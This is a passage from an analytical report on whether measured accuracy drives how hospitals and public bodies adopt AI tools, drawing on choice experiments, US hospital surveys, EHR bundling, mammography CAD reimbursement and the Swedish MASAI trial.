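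Bellé and colleagues later asked another sample of participants why they would follow advice to take the worse of two products. Some trusted the ministry. Others supposed that it knew of an advantage the assessment had missed, or wanted to use the same software as their colleagues elsewhere. One compared the choice to buying a scooter instead of a big motorbike because one only needs to get around the city centre. These people cared about performance but doubted that the stated measure covered everything they needed, much as a hospital might doubt that a maker's AUROC will hold for its own patients.

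Other answers support the blame-avoidance account. One participant valued guidelines because they help officials avoid lawsuits, and another expected the professional association's choice to offer legal protection. But people are not always good at explaining their own choices, and these participants were explaining what they would do in a hypothetical case.

### Words and tables

The remaining six experiments used a single sample of 164 people and varied how participants learned that one option was worse. For software, they read a general statement, a statement that Orion was slightly inferior in four named respects, or a table of scores out of 100. In the table, Orion scored two points lower on every row: 72 against 74 for ease of use, 87 against 89 for speed, 91 against 93 for accuracy and 74 against 76 for technical support. The accompanying text attributed the scores to an "entirely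 reliable independent agency".

Bellé and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing Orion are the share of people who choose it divided by the share who do not. In Experiment 2, the odds were 0.119 ÷ 0.881 ≈ 0.135 in the control group and 0.413 ÷ 0.587 ≈ 0.704 with the ministry's advice, so the odds ratio was 0.704 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 5.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the advice had no effect. The ranges in brackets below are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published test statistics.

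| How participants learned that Orion was worse | Ministry's advice | Best-regarded organisations | Professional association |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statement | 5.1 (1.7–14.6) | 8.3 (2.9–23.9) | 4.6 (1.5–13.6) |
| Four features named in words | 3.9 (1.3–11.8) | 3.1 (1.0–9.8) | 2.1 (0.6–6.5) |
| Table of scores | 1.9 (0.7–5.5) | 2.2 (0.7–6.3) | 1.7 (0.6–5.0) |

The bottom row does not show that letting people work out the difference from numbers neutralised the pressure, although Bellé and colleagues conclude that it did. None of the three effects is statistically significant, but the estimates are all still close to 2, and the intervals include both no effect and a fivefold increase in the odds. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment had little chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Detecting one four times out of five would take roughly 240 people per group if 12%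 of the control group chose the worse software, as in Experiment 2.

Showing that the table reduced the pressure requires a test of the difference between the two effects, not just a significant effect with words and a non-significant one with numbers. For the ministry's advice, the fall from 3.9 to 1.9 could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that a table of scores weakens outside pressure is stronger in the parallel experiments on training courses. When participants read about the difference in words, the odds ratios were 3.8 for advice from the head of human resources and 3.9 for the example of the best colleagues. When they saw a table, both were 0.99. The ratio for the example of former classmates and colleagues rose slightly, from 2.1 to 2.6. Together, the results suggest that a table probably weakens outside pressure, but they don't establish by how much or whether it does so for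 software.

If the effect is real, it is somewhat surprising, because the table showed participants that they would lose only two points in 100 by following the ministry, which should have made following it more attractive. Perhaps people who compare numbers for themselves feel more responsible for the result. The participants may also have become used to the question, since the same 164 people took part in all six experiments.

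### How much accuracy would radiologists give up?

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between invented products that differ in several features at once. The researcher assumes that each product has a value to the respondent, made up of a weight for each of its features plus a random part. If V₁ and V₂ are the systematic parts of the values of two products, the usual model gives the probability of choosing the first over the second as

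exp(V₁) ÷ (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂))

The researcher then finds the weights that best fit the choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one euro gives the price respondents would pay for that feature.

In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) report an experiment in which 114 German radiologists each made ten choices. Each choice offered two AI tools and the option of taking neither. The radiologists were unusually close to real buyers, since 58% were self-employed in their own practices. The tools differed in supplier, task, time saved (10%, 30% or 50%), price (€3, €6 or €9 per scan) and quality. A tool of "same" quality found the abnormalities that the radiologist would also have found, and a "better" one found abnormalities that the radiologist would have missed even after a long look.

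Time savings accounted for 38% of the measured importance, the task for 32%, quality for 22% and the supplier, whose effect was not statistically significant, for 8%. These percentages exclude price. Adding it, using the published weights, puts price first at about 31% and lowers time savings to 26% and quality to 15%. Quality still had a clear effect. Respondents would have paid about €3 more per scan for a tool that found what they would miss, compared with about €5 more for a tool that saved 50% of their time instead of 10%.

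But the 38% and 22% depend heavily on the range of options in the survey, so they are not fixed measures of what radiologists value. By the same weights, moving from a 10% to a 30% time saving was worth almost exactly as much as moving from "same" to "better" quality. If the largest time saving offered had been 30%, time and quality would have received about equal weight.

The survey covered only a narrow range of quality. Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include tools that performed worse than the radiologist, but they dropped this level because the experts who tested the survey avoided every such tool, however cheap or fast it was. So the 22% measures how much radiologists care about quality once a tool is already as good as they are. Performing worse than the radiologist seems to have been almost enough to rule a tool out. This fits the mildest version of the claim about adoption, in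 which accuracy is only an entry requirement.

The way practices are paid may partly explain the preference for speed. German outpatient practices earn money mainly by volume, and von Wedel and Hagist point out that the system offers little financial reward for better quality. A radiologist can bill for more scans by reading them faster, but usually earns nothing more for finding an extra tumour. The researchers suspect that quality would matter more if insurers paid for it. Respondents who managed a budget were also more sensitive to price.

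The German result is not typical, since most choice experiments on medical AI have found effectiveness to be the most important feature. But most of these experiments surveyed patients or members of the public, who do not buy the tools and gain nothing when a radiologist works faster. Effectiveness usually ranks first for diagnosis, while ease of use and speed more often rival it in importance for tools that support clinicians' decisions.

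### The NHS buyers

Few researchers have tested how hospital buyers and their advisers make such choices. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Curiello, 2025), a doctoral thesis, includes an interim analysis of an experiment with NHS staff involved in buying AI. Each participant was shown 12 pairs of clinical decision aids and could choose one tool from each pair or neither. The tools varied in accuracy, usability, explainability, fairness across patient groups and how well they could adapt to NHS standards. Curiello concludes that ethical and interpretability factors, especially fairness and explainability, influenced participants more than accuracy did.

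The data cannot support that conclusion. The analysis includes only 33 people, against a target of at least 80, and none of the ten estimated effects is statistically significant at the 5% level. The coefficient for the lowest level of fairness is −1.67 in the text but −1.0 in the table of results, and the coefficient for the middle level of accuracy is 0.97 in the text but 0.20 in the table. The text presents the accuracy coefficient as evidence of a preference for higher accuracy, although it applies to tools that are 90% to 94% accurate, below the top level of 95% or more. In the table, the estimate for the middle level is slightly higher than for the top one, probably because of noise.

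Curiello also calculates that buyers would need 42% more accuracy to accept a one-level drop in fairness, but this figure is unreliable. It comes from dividing the effect of fairness by the effect of accuracy, which is so uncertain that it could be positive or negative. Dividing by a number that may be close to zero can produce almost any answer. The increase is also impossible for a tool that is already right 90% of the time.

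The top level of accuracy also meant that peer-reviewed studies had validated the tool, while the bottom level covered tools validated only by their developer. Even with a larger sample, the design could not show whether buyers who prefer the top level care about accuracy, independent evidence or both. It also leaves out price, so it cannot show whether buyers would still prioritize accuracy on a tight budget. The list of features does offer a little evidence that accuracy matters. It began with 44 candidates from the literature, and accuracy was among the five that remained after a panel of NHS clinical information officers helped narrow it down.

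### Why real purchases may give accuracy less weight

Accuracy is usually easier to act on in an experiment than in a real purchase. Bellé and colleagues told participants that the packages were otherwise identical and that the scores came from a reliable agency. The English panels that bought chest X-ray software had no comparison between products to consult. A person who values accuracy equally in both settings can give it full weight in the experiment and very little in the purchase, because only the experiment provides an accuracy figure they can trust.

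Surveys also ask people to compare products on only a few features, including accuracy. In Tingling and Parent's control group, the two products differed only in their score, and almost everyone followed it. The German radiologists compared five features and gave quality a modest share of the weight. A real bid may include hundreds of pages on data protection, support, contracts and integration, so buyers may overlook accuracy or give it little weight.

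Respondents also do not have to pay for the tools they choose. The model fitted by von Wedel and Hagist implies that radiologists would choose an average tool over no tool 81% of the time. In the same survey, 35% said they intended to invest in AI, 18% said they did not and 46% were unsure. Some of those who were unsure may have bought a tool later, but the gap suggests that radiologists are much readier to choose a tool in an experiment than to buy one. Respondents may also want to appear conscientious. Curiello argues that this affects choice experiments less than direct questions, because people have to give something up to get what they want. That is plausible when respondents must trade accuracy against time or money, but less so when one option is simply worse than the other.

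These experiments also left out the cost of replacing an installed tool. Suppose a German practice reads 10,000 suitable scans a year and, like the average respondent, would pay €3 more per scan for a tool that finds what its radiologists miss. The better tool is then worth about €30,000 a year more to the practice than its current one. If switching costs €100,000 in integration and training, the practice needs more than three years to recover the money and may well decide to wait. Its radiologists would still choose the better tool in a survey that didn't mention the old one.

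The experiments could also understate how much accuracy matters in real decisions. Radiologists answering a survey face no consequences for a missed cancer, but those who buy a poor tool may have to answer to patients and courts. The Italian officials choosing school management software might resist a ministry's advice more firmly if the worse option put lives at risk. In the experiments that tested outside pressure, the differences in performance were also small or vague, which made them easy to ignore.

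One useful experiment would ask hospital buyers to choose between keeping an installed tool and paying to connect a better one, varying the cost of switching and the size of the improvement. It could also present the improvement in different ways, for instance by showing some buyers each tool's AUROC and others the share of its alarms that are correct.

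## Surveys of organisations that have adopted AI

The choice experiments did not include the systems that buyers already own. In surveys of American hospitals, a hospital's electronic health record vendor is one of the best predictors of whether the hospital uses any AI.

Most of this evidence comes from a questionnaire that the American Hospital Association sends each year to the chief executives of US hospitals. It asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology fill it in. The 2023 edition was the first to ask about predictive models, which estimate risks such as sepsis or a missed appointment. In *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues analysed the answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals used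 predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

Nong and colleagues also found that 79% of hospitals using models had some from their health-record supplier, 59% had some from outside companies, and 54% had built their own. Respondents could name several sources, so the 79% figure does not show that these hospitals preferred their record supplier to its rivals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, only 24% relied on that supplier alone.

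Adoption has since grown quickly, above all for generative AI, which writes text. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025 and found that 81% used AI of some kind, 69% used predictive AI and 77% used generative AI. The 77% can't be compared directly with the 32% for 2024, as it often is, because the 2024 question covered only generative AI built into the health record. On that narrower definition, use still rose from 31.5% to 61%. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Such software is not really a decision aid, so the 77% is a poor guide to how many hospitals let a language model advise on decisions.

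### Which hospitals adopt

Richwine and colleagues estimated how much each hospital characteristic changes the chance that a hospital uses AI, with the other measured characteristics held constant. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Characteristic | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a hospital system (a group under common control) | +24.4 (19.0 to 29.9) | +16.3 (11.0 to 21.6) |
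| Uses Epic's health record | +21.0 (16.6 to 25.4) | +20.2 (15.9 to 24.5) |
| Is large rather than small | +13.8 (7.1 to 20.5) | +8.6 (2.3 to 14.9) |
| Has an operating margin in the top fifth | +12.9 (8.4 to 17.4) | +10.6 (6.0 to 15.2) |

A hospital system can share the cost of data staff and integration among its members, which may be why its hospitals were also 43 points more likely to build their own predictive models. A system may also make one decision for all its hospitals, as the answers from for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, suggest. In 2023, 85% of for-profit hospitals reported evaluating most of their models for accuracy, and the same share reported evaluating most of them for bias. A year later, both figures were 83%. Head offices probably answered for many hospitals at once, in which case the 2,203 hospitals represent far fewer separate decisions.

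All the characteristics in the table describe the buyer. None of these surveys could include a tool's accuracy as a predictor of adoption, because the questionnaire records what a hospital uses AI for but not which product it uses or how well that product performs. So the large effect of the record supplier does not show that accuracy matters little. Epic's customers might use more AI partly because Epic offers better tools than its rivals. To test this, researchers would need to know which products each hospital could have bought and how they performed in external validation.

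### How bundling works

Bundling means supplying a tool as part of a larger system the organisation already has. The organisation may have bought that system for reasons unrelated to AI. A hospital, for example, buys a health record system, moves its laboratory results, bills and patient messages into it, and trains its staff. Replacing the system would mean doing all this again. The commentary *A problem of Epic proportion* lists "prohibitively high switching costs" among the barriers that smaller suppliers face.

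The record supplier then adds a prediction model. The patient data are already in the system, and the score can appear on a screen that nurses already use, so the hospital can switch the model on with little work. A model from an outside company needs a contract, a security review and a connection to the record. Qventus' *Beyond the pilot* (2026) reports a survey of just over 60 technology leaders at US health systems, in which 51% said managing AI suppliers and installing their products took 11% to 25% of their IT capacity.

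Bundled pricing can increase how much more an outside model must be worth to a hospital than the vendor's own. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says Epic sells some of its AI tools together at a single price. Suppose a hospital pays $500,000 a year for ten tools, including a sepsis model. The hospital saves nothing by turning down the sepsis model, so an outside model that costs $60,000 a year must be worth at least $60,000 more to it than Epic's, even before integration costs. If Epic sold its sepsis model separately for $50,000 a year, the outside model would need to be worth only $10,000 more.

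Wachter writes in *Damn it, they're good* that Epic usually announces a tool six to twelve months before it is ready, and that many hospitals then put off buying a rival's. One administrator told him that a B-grade tool from Epic would beat an A-minus tool from anyone else. This administrator recognised the difference in quality and would presumably have refused a failing tool, which fits the mildest version of the claim that adoption is largely independent of measured accuracy. But Wachter's informants are anonymous, and he advises three companies that may compete with Epic, so the remark is better evidence that some administrators reason this way than that many do.

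The survey data support a more limited account of bundling than Wachter's. Among hospitals using generative AI, Epic's customers were 42 percentage points more likely than others to have tools from their record supplier, but no less likely to have tools from outside companies. Bundled tools seem to supplement outside ones at least as often as they replace them. The choice of supplier also depends on the task. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% relied entirely on their record supplier, while 73% of those that used it to help interpret medical images relied entirely on other sources. Messages are part of the health record, whereas images are usually stored in a separate archive, so ease of integration probably matters more than loyalty to the supplier.

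Richwine and colleagues also found that hospitals with AI from their record supplier used it for about 2.5 more of the 16 listed purposes. They suggest that tools built into existing workflows encourage wider use. That may be right, but a hospital that uses AI for more purposes also has more chances to get a tool from any given source. Hospitals with tools from outside companies also reported 1.2 more uses, and those that had built their own reported 1.7 more.

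Note-writing software may soon provide a better test of bundling. In 2025, 85% of hospitals using generative AI had tools from outside companies. Epic released its own note-writer on 4 February 2026 (Axios, *Health tech startups grapple with EHRs' embrace of AI*, 2026). If many hospitals replace their specialist note-writers with Epic's without evidence that it writes better notes, that would strongly support the bundling explanation.

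Some evidence suggests that hospitals are becoming less willing to wait for their record supplier. In a Qventus survey, 22% of respondents said they would wait 18 months for their supplier's version of a tool, compared with 52% who said they would wait in answer to a similar question in 2025. However, Qventus sells AI to hospitals, and the alternative in its question was a "proven" outside product, ready in three months with a guaranteed return. Few outside companies make such an offer, and 53% of the same respondents complained that AI suppliers would not guarantee returns or share the risk.

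### How many hospitals test their tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), published by the federal government's health IT office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data. Another 15% did not know whether anyone had done so, and only about 3% appear to have said that nobody had. 74% had evaluated some models for bias. These figures contradict the common complaint that nobody checks whether medical AI works locally, at least if the complaint is taken literally.

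This 82% includes hospitals that evaluated only a few of their models, while Nong's 61% seems to count only hospitals that evaluated all or most of theirs. The equivalent of the 82% was already 80% in 2023, so the gap between the two figures does not show that testing surged within a year. Counting only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, Chang and colleagues report a rise from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias.

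Even this smaller rise did not happen everywhere:

| Share of users that evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of the leading record supplier (Epic) | 69% | 80% |
| Customers of other suppliers | 53% | 52% |
| Members of hospital systems | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |

The increase came from hospitals that were already testing more than the rest. Nong and colleagues had earlier found more testing among hospitals that build their own models, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. The size of the increase is uncertain. Everson, Nong and Richwine used the same 2024 survey but a somewhat wider group of hospitals, and found that 66% evaluated all or most models for accuracy, not 71%.

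Hospitals may also overstate how much they test because they know that algorithmic bias worries people, as MedTech Dive notes in its account of Nong's work. But they would have to exaggerate enormously for the true figure to be close to zero. The claim that nobody checks is almost certainly false of large hospital systems, though it is closer to the truth for independent hospitals, most of which did not report evaluating the majority of their models.

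### What counts as an evaluation

The questionnaire asked what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system" for accuracy, with sensitivity and specificity as examples, but it did not ask when they were evaluated. A hospital that tested a model a year after switching it on would have given the same answer as one that tested it before signing a contract, and only the second test could have influenced the purchase. The survey therefore does not show that hospitals often fail to assess models on their own patients before deploying them, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* claims in its opening, though the claim may be true.

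The questionnaire also did not ask how thorough the evaluation was. Suppose a sepsis model's alarms are correct 15% of the time, and a hospital reviews 50 of them. It should expect seven or eight to be correct, but chance could easily produce anything from three to twelve. The hospital might therefore conclude that 6% of the alarms are correct, or 24%, a difference that could decide whether the model is worth having. Another hospital might review thousands of patient stays and get a far more reliable figure, but both would count as having evaluated the model.

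Hospitals differ in how they review AI tools. In Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025), Nong described her interviews at 13 academic medical centres, where some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool and others left the decision to one person. By 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI said that a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, but that figure would include committees that seldom met and approved whatever the supplier sent.

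The survey also did not cover what hospitals did with the results, which is the information most needed to judge whether accuracy affects adoption. One case shows that a local review can change how a hospital uses a tool. Clinicians at UCSF examined software that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that the clinic could book a second patient into the same slot. The software used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and patients who turned up to a double-booked slot would get less time with the doctor. The health system decided against double-booking and offered patients likely to miss appointments flexible times, video appointments and help with transport. The clinicians objected to the planned use of the predictions rather than their accuracy, and a single case does not show how often a poor accuracy result leads to a change.

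A hospital that cannot test a tool itself might rely on the supplier's documentation. Federal rules require suppliers of electronic health records to publish information about the predictive tools they provide, including how they manage the risks. *Electronic Health Record Developer Adherence to Federal AI Risk Transparency Requirements* examined the disclosures of 35 suppliers and found them inconsistent and often incomplete, although all 35 suppliers were certified. A small hospital may therefore have no test results of its own and no usable ones from the supplier.

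### Do hospitals that test adopt sooner?

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, come closest to relating accuracy to adoption. They counted how many of three checks each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models: evaluation for accuracy, evaluation for bias, and monitoring after launch. They compared that count with the hospital's plans for generative AI in 2024.

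| Checks on predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, and that the record supplier and money may drive adoption more than the ability to test does. The first conclusion holds only among hospitals that did some checks, because those that did none were the slowest to adopt. Hospitals that did all three checks were about as likely as those that did one or two to have generative AI or plan to have it within a year, but more of them were still planning.

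For-profit hospitals account for part of this pattern because they reported a lot of checking and mostly planned to start using generative AI within a year. But after adjusting for ownership and other characteristics, Everson and colleagues still found that hospitals doing all three checks were 12 points less likely than those doing one to be using generative AI already rather than planning to. The hospitals that check most may be waiting for better evidence, as the researchers suggest, or their review committees may be slow. The survey measures whether hospitals test their models, but not the results of those tests.

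The researchers also think that imitation helped generative AI spread so fast, and cite Tingling and Parent's experiment with managers. They can't test this with their own data, because their questionnaire didn't cover what respondents knew about other hospitals' choices.

### Public hospitals and private firms

States, counties and cities own about a fifth of the hospitals in these surveys. In 2024, 44% of government-owned hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 80% of non-profit ones. Of the hospitals that used it, 53% of government-owned ones had evaluated most of their models for accuracy, compared with 72% of non-profits. Public ownership probably explains only a small part of the gap in adoption. After Richwine and colleagues adjusted the 2025 data for size, location, record supplier and finances, non-profit hospitals were only 8 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI.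 These figures are a poor guide to welfare offices or police forces, which buy different tools from different suppliers.

Research on firms more often examines what employees think. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) reviews 197 articles on AI adoption. Researchers typically measure employees' willingness to use AI by asking whether they agree with statements such as "I would find the technology useful in my job". Yalcinkaya and Bidwell assume that the organisation is already willing to use AI, so their review explains little about why a firm buys one tool and not another.

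Yalcinkaya and Bidwell name trust as the most frequently identified predictor of adoption and write that "reliability and accuracy signals" strengthen it. The evidence they describe concerns perceived reliability, so it does not show that firms adopt the more accurate tools. Perceived reliability depends heavily on an employee's early experiences with a tool, which can mislead. A tool that is right 95% of the time has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five cases, while a tool that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of getting all five right. Some employees will therefore understandably trust the less accurate tool more.

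Answers about usefulness have a further weakness when the same person also reports an intention to use the tool. People who are enthusiastic about AI in general tend to give high scores on both questions, so the answers will correlate even if respondents know nothing about how the tool performs. Managers who approved the purchase also have a reason to call the tool useful if they are surveyed afterwards.

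Lai, Lai and Lowry (2016), in *Technology Evaluation and Imitation*, studied large Chinese firms' adoption of enterprise resource planning software, which combines a company's finance, staffing, supply and production records. They argued that because managers can't weigh every relevant fact about such complex software, they evaluate what they can and also look at what other firms do. They found that both evaluation and imitation predicted adoption and how fully firms worked the software into their operations. Like the experiments with managers and officials, this finding counts against treating evaluation and imitation as rival explanations.

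But the finding does not show that measured quality drove adoption. Lai and colleagues describe evaluation as a rational assessment of a technology's "objective characteristics", yet their examples include perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use, which are beliefs. A careful trial, a persuasive salesperson or a competitor's success may convince a manager that software is useful. If the competitor's success did so, researchers who count the belief as evaluation will mistake an effect of imitation for an effect of evaluation.

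## What institutions did when payment or evidence changed

Surveys show which hospitals use AI, but not what those hospitals would do if a tool began to earn more money or failed a test. Learning that requires cases where payment or evidence changed while the tool stayed much the same. The best-documented case is the use of software in the United States to read mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer.

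Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each mark needs a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such product in 1998. Three years later, radiologists were using CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare increased what it paid for CAD, and use grew quickly. *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) counted Medicare claims and found that CAD was used in 2.26 million of 5.73 million screening mammograms in 2004 (39%) and 4.31 million of 5.83 million in 2008 (74%).

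The extra fee was $17.14 per mammogram in 2002 and $19.13 from March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Of the later fee, $3.31 was for the radiologist's reading and $15.82 was for equipment and running costs, so most of the money went to the owner of the machines, who also decided whether to buy the software.

Suppose a clinic screens 5,000 Medicare patients a year, and a CAD system costs $150,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year. The system then costs $40,000 a year and brings in about $96,000. The clinic makes a profit even if CAD finds no extra cancers, because the payment P in the value model exceeds the price C regardless of the system's accuracy.

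### Was it the payment?

The timing fits well, and *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, a review article, credits the fee with the dramatic growth in CAD. But the fee changed for the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected clinics to compare against. New technologies also tend to spread slowly at first and then faster, so CAD use might have grown quickly around 2002 anyway. About one mammography facility in ten had bought CAD within three years of its approval, so some buyers did not need the higher fee.

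Digital mammography spread in the same decade. CAD works on digital images, so clinics that used film had to scan each one first, a step that digital machines removed. The switch to digital probably explains part of CAD's later growth, but it does not explain the early growth well. In a large network of American screening centres, only 5% of mammograms in 2003 were both digital and read with CAD. A year later, 39% of Medicare's screening mammograms involved CAD, so most of those were probably still on film. The comparison is rough because the network also screened younger women.

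Fear of lawsuits may also have led clinics to adopt CAD. A radiologist who misses a tumour might not want to explain in court why the clinic had no software to look for it. But CAD can also weaken the radiologist's defence if it marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark. There is also no obvious reason why this fear would have grown so sharply just after 2002.

The review article suggests that the fee was a response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms, which was poorly paid work. If so, the shortage could have encouraged both Medicare to pay for CAD and clinics to buy it. But CAD was not an obvious way to save radiologists time. On the most optimistic estimate, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks in the process.

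Payment remains the best single explanation of why CAD spread rapidly when it did. But payment may have acted partly as an endorsement, since Congress had required Medicare to cover CAD and a clinic could reasonably have taken this as a sign that the software worked.

### What the evidence on CAD changed

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with CAD and 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without. Specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way.

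The gap in sensitivity could be due to chance. After adjustment for patients' age and other characteristics, the data are compatible with CAD lowering sensitivity from 87% to about 80% or raising it to about 88%. They are therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit than for any harm. The 107 radiologists who read images both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Differences in skill between radiologists cannot explain that gap, but these radiologists may have used CAD on harder images.

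The original buyers may still have considered accuracy. In 2002 they had promising test results from selected sets of mammograms, and some early studies in clinics had reported up to 20% higher sensitivity. A clinic that cared only about finding cancers might well have bought CAD.

That defence is weaker for later years. Results from seven facilities in three states that had introduced CAD by 2002 were in print by 2007. Specificity had fallen from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies had risen by about 20%, while the number of cancers found had hardly changed. Clinics still kept using CAD. MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017) describes a survey by John Keen and colleagues of a random sample of 400 of the roughly 8,500 certified facilities. According to Radiology Business, the survey found that 91.4% of facilities with digital mammography used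 CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. With a sample of this size, those differences could easily be due to chance.

Keen and colleagues suggest that radiologists may not have known about the negative studies, or may not have accepted them. Many also believed that CAD helped them spot microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. Lehman and colleagues found some support for this belief. Radiologists using CAD detected more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts (1.2 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.9 without it). Doctors disagree about whether finding more of these cases helps women, because many would never become dangerous. A clinic that thought it did help could have kept CAD for the sake of accuracy, judged by a different measure from the one Lehman and colleagues emphasised.

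### When the payment shrank and then ended

The proportion of facilities using CAD did not fall as payment for it declined, though one might expect it to if payment had made clinics adopt CAD. By 2015 Medicare was paying roughly $7 per mammogram for CAD, while many private insurers still paid over $20.

A fee can be too small to justify buying a tool but large enough to justify keeping one. At $7 per mammogram, the clinic in the example above would collect $35,000 a year from Medicare, less than the $40,000 annual cost of a new system. But a clinic that already owned a system would pay only the $10,000 annual upkeep, so it would be $25,000 a year better off if it kept using it.

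The separate fee then disappeared. Aubry and Verhovshek (2017), in *Billing and Coding*, explain that the standard billing codes for 2017 covered mammography "including CAD when performed", and that Medicare's codes had the same wording. A clinic received the same amount with or without the software. Keen's last survey came just before this change, so it does not show whether clinics responded. A later count would have to separate the old software from newer AI products that do a similar job. If payment drove adoption, clinics would have kept their existing systems but replaced fewer of them when they wore out.

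The evidence on accuracy may have influenced the people who paid for CAD more than those who used it. In 2015, Diagnostic Imaging quoted a call for Congress to withdraw the Medicare benefit. Under its policy *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography* (2016), Kaiser Permanente refused to pay separately for CAD for commercial members in Washington State from March 2016 until the new codes made it part of the price of a mammogram. The policy gives no reason, so the link to the research is only a guess based on timing. It is plausible because an insurer saves money by acting on a negative study, while a clinic with a working system loses money.

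### AI readers in Sweden

There is much better evidence for today's AI mammogram readers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or ordinary screening. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas.

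| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a mammogram that seemed normal. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but the trial's main aim was to check that AI did not lead to many more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18%. The gain in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance. These sensitivities are not comparable with Lehman's, because the Swedish team followed women for about two years and Lehman's team for only one.

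Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which gives a Swedish region that runs a screening programme another reason to like these results. Reading mammograms from 53,000 women twice would take 106,000 readings, so AI saved roughly 47,000. A region short of radiologists would want the software even if it were only as accurate as the second radiologist it replaced. American clinics cannot save as much this way, because they usually have one radiologist read each screening mammogram.

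When the final results came out, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that many Swedish regions had already begun to use AI in screening. They could have relied on earlier evidence, since the team had already published results on safety, workload and cancers found. Lång also described the hurdle to adoption as rather low, since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing IT systems.

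The regions went about it differently. In Värmland, an official told Sectra, a supplier of medical imaging systems, that the region wanted to relieve its overworked radiologists. The region drew up a shortlist, partly from a trade fair, and evaluated several algorithms before choosing Transpara. In Östergötland, a research project put AI into routine screening while acknowledging in its registry entry, which Syfrah reproduces, that much validation remained. In Skåne, the region's own assessment unit, HTA syd, reviewed the evidence in *Artificiell intelligens vid bröstcancerscreening med mammografi* (2024), with Lång among the experts.

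These three accounts suggest that the shortage of radiologists created the demand for AI, and that at least some regions then used evidence to decide whether it was acceptable or which product to buy. None of the accounts mentions a special fee for using AI. But three regions are a small sample, and Sectra has an interest in making a customer's purchase look careful.

A region that follows the evidence closely may still use software that nobody has tested in a trial. The MASAI trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. By February 2026 the Danish screening programme was using version 2.1.0-B, according to slides by Vejborg (2026). The trial's figures do not strictly apply to the newer version, though it may well be better.

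### Seventy-three trials of government letters

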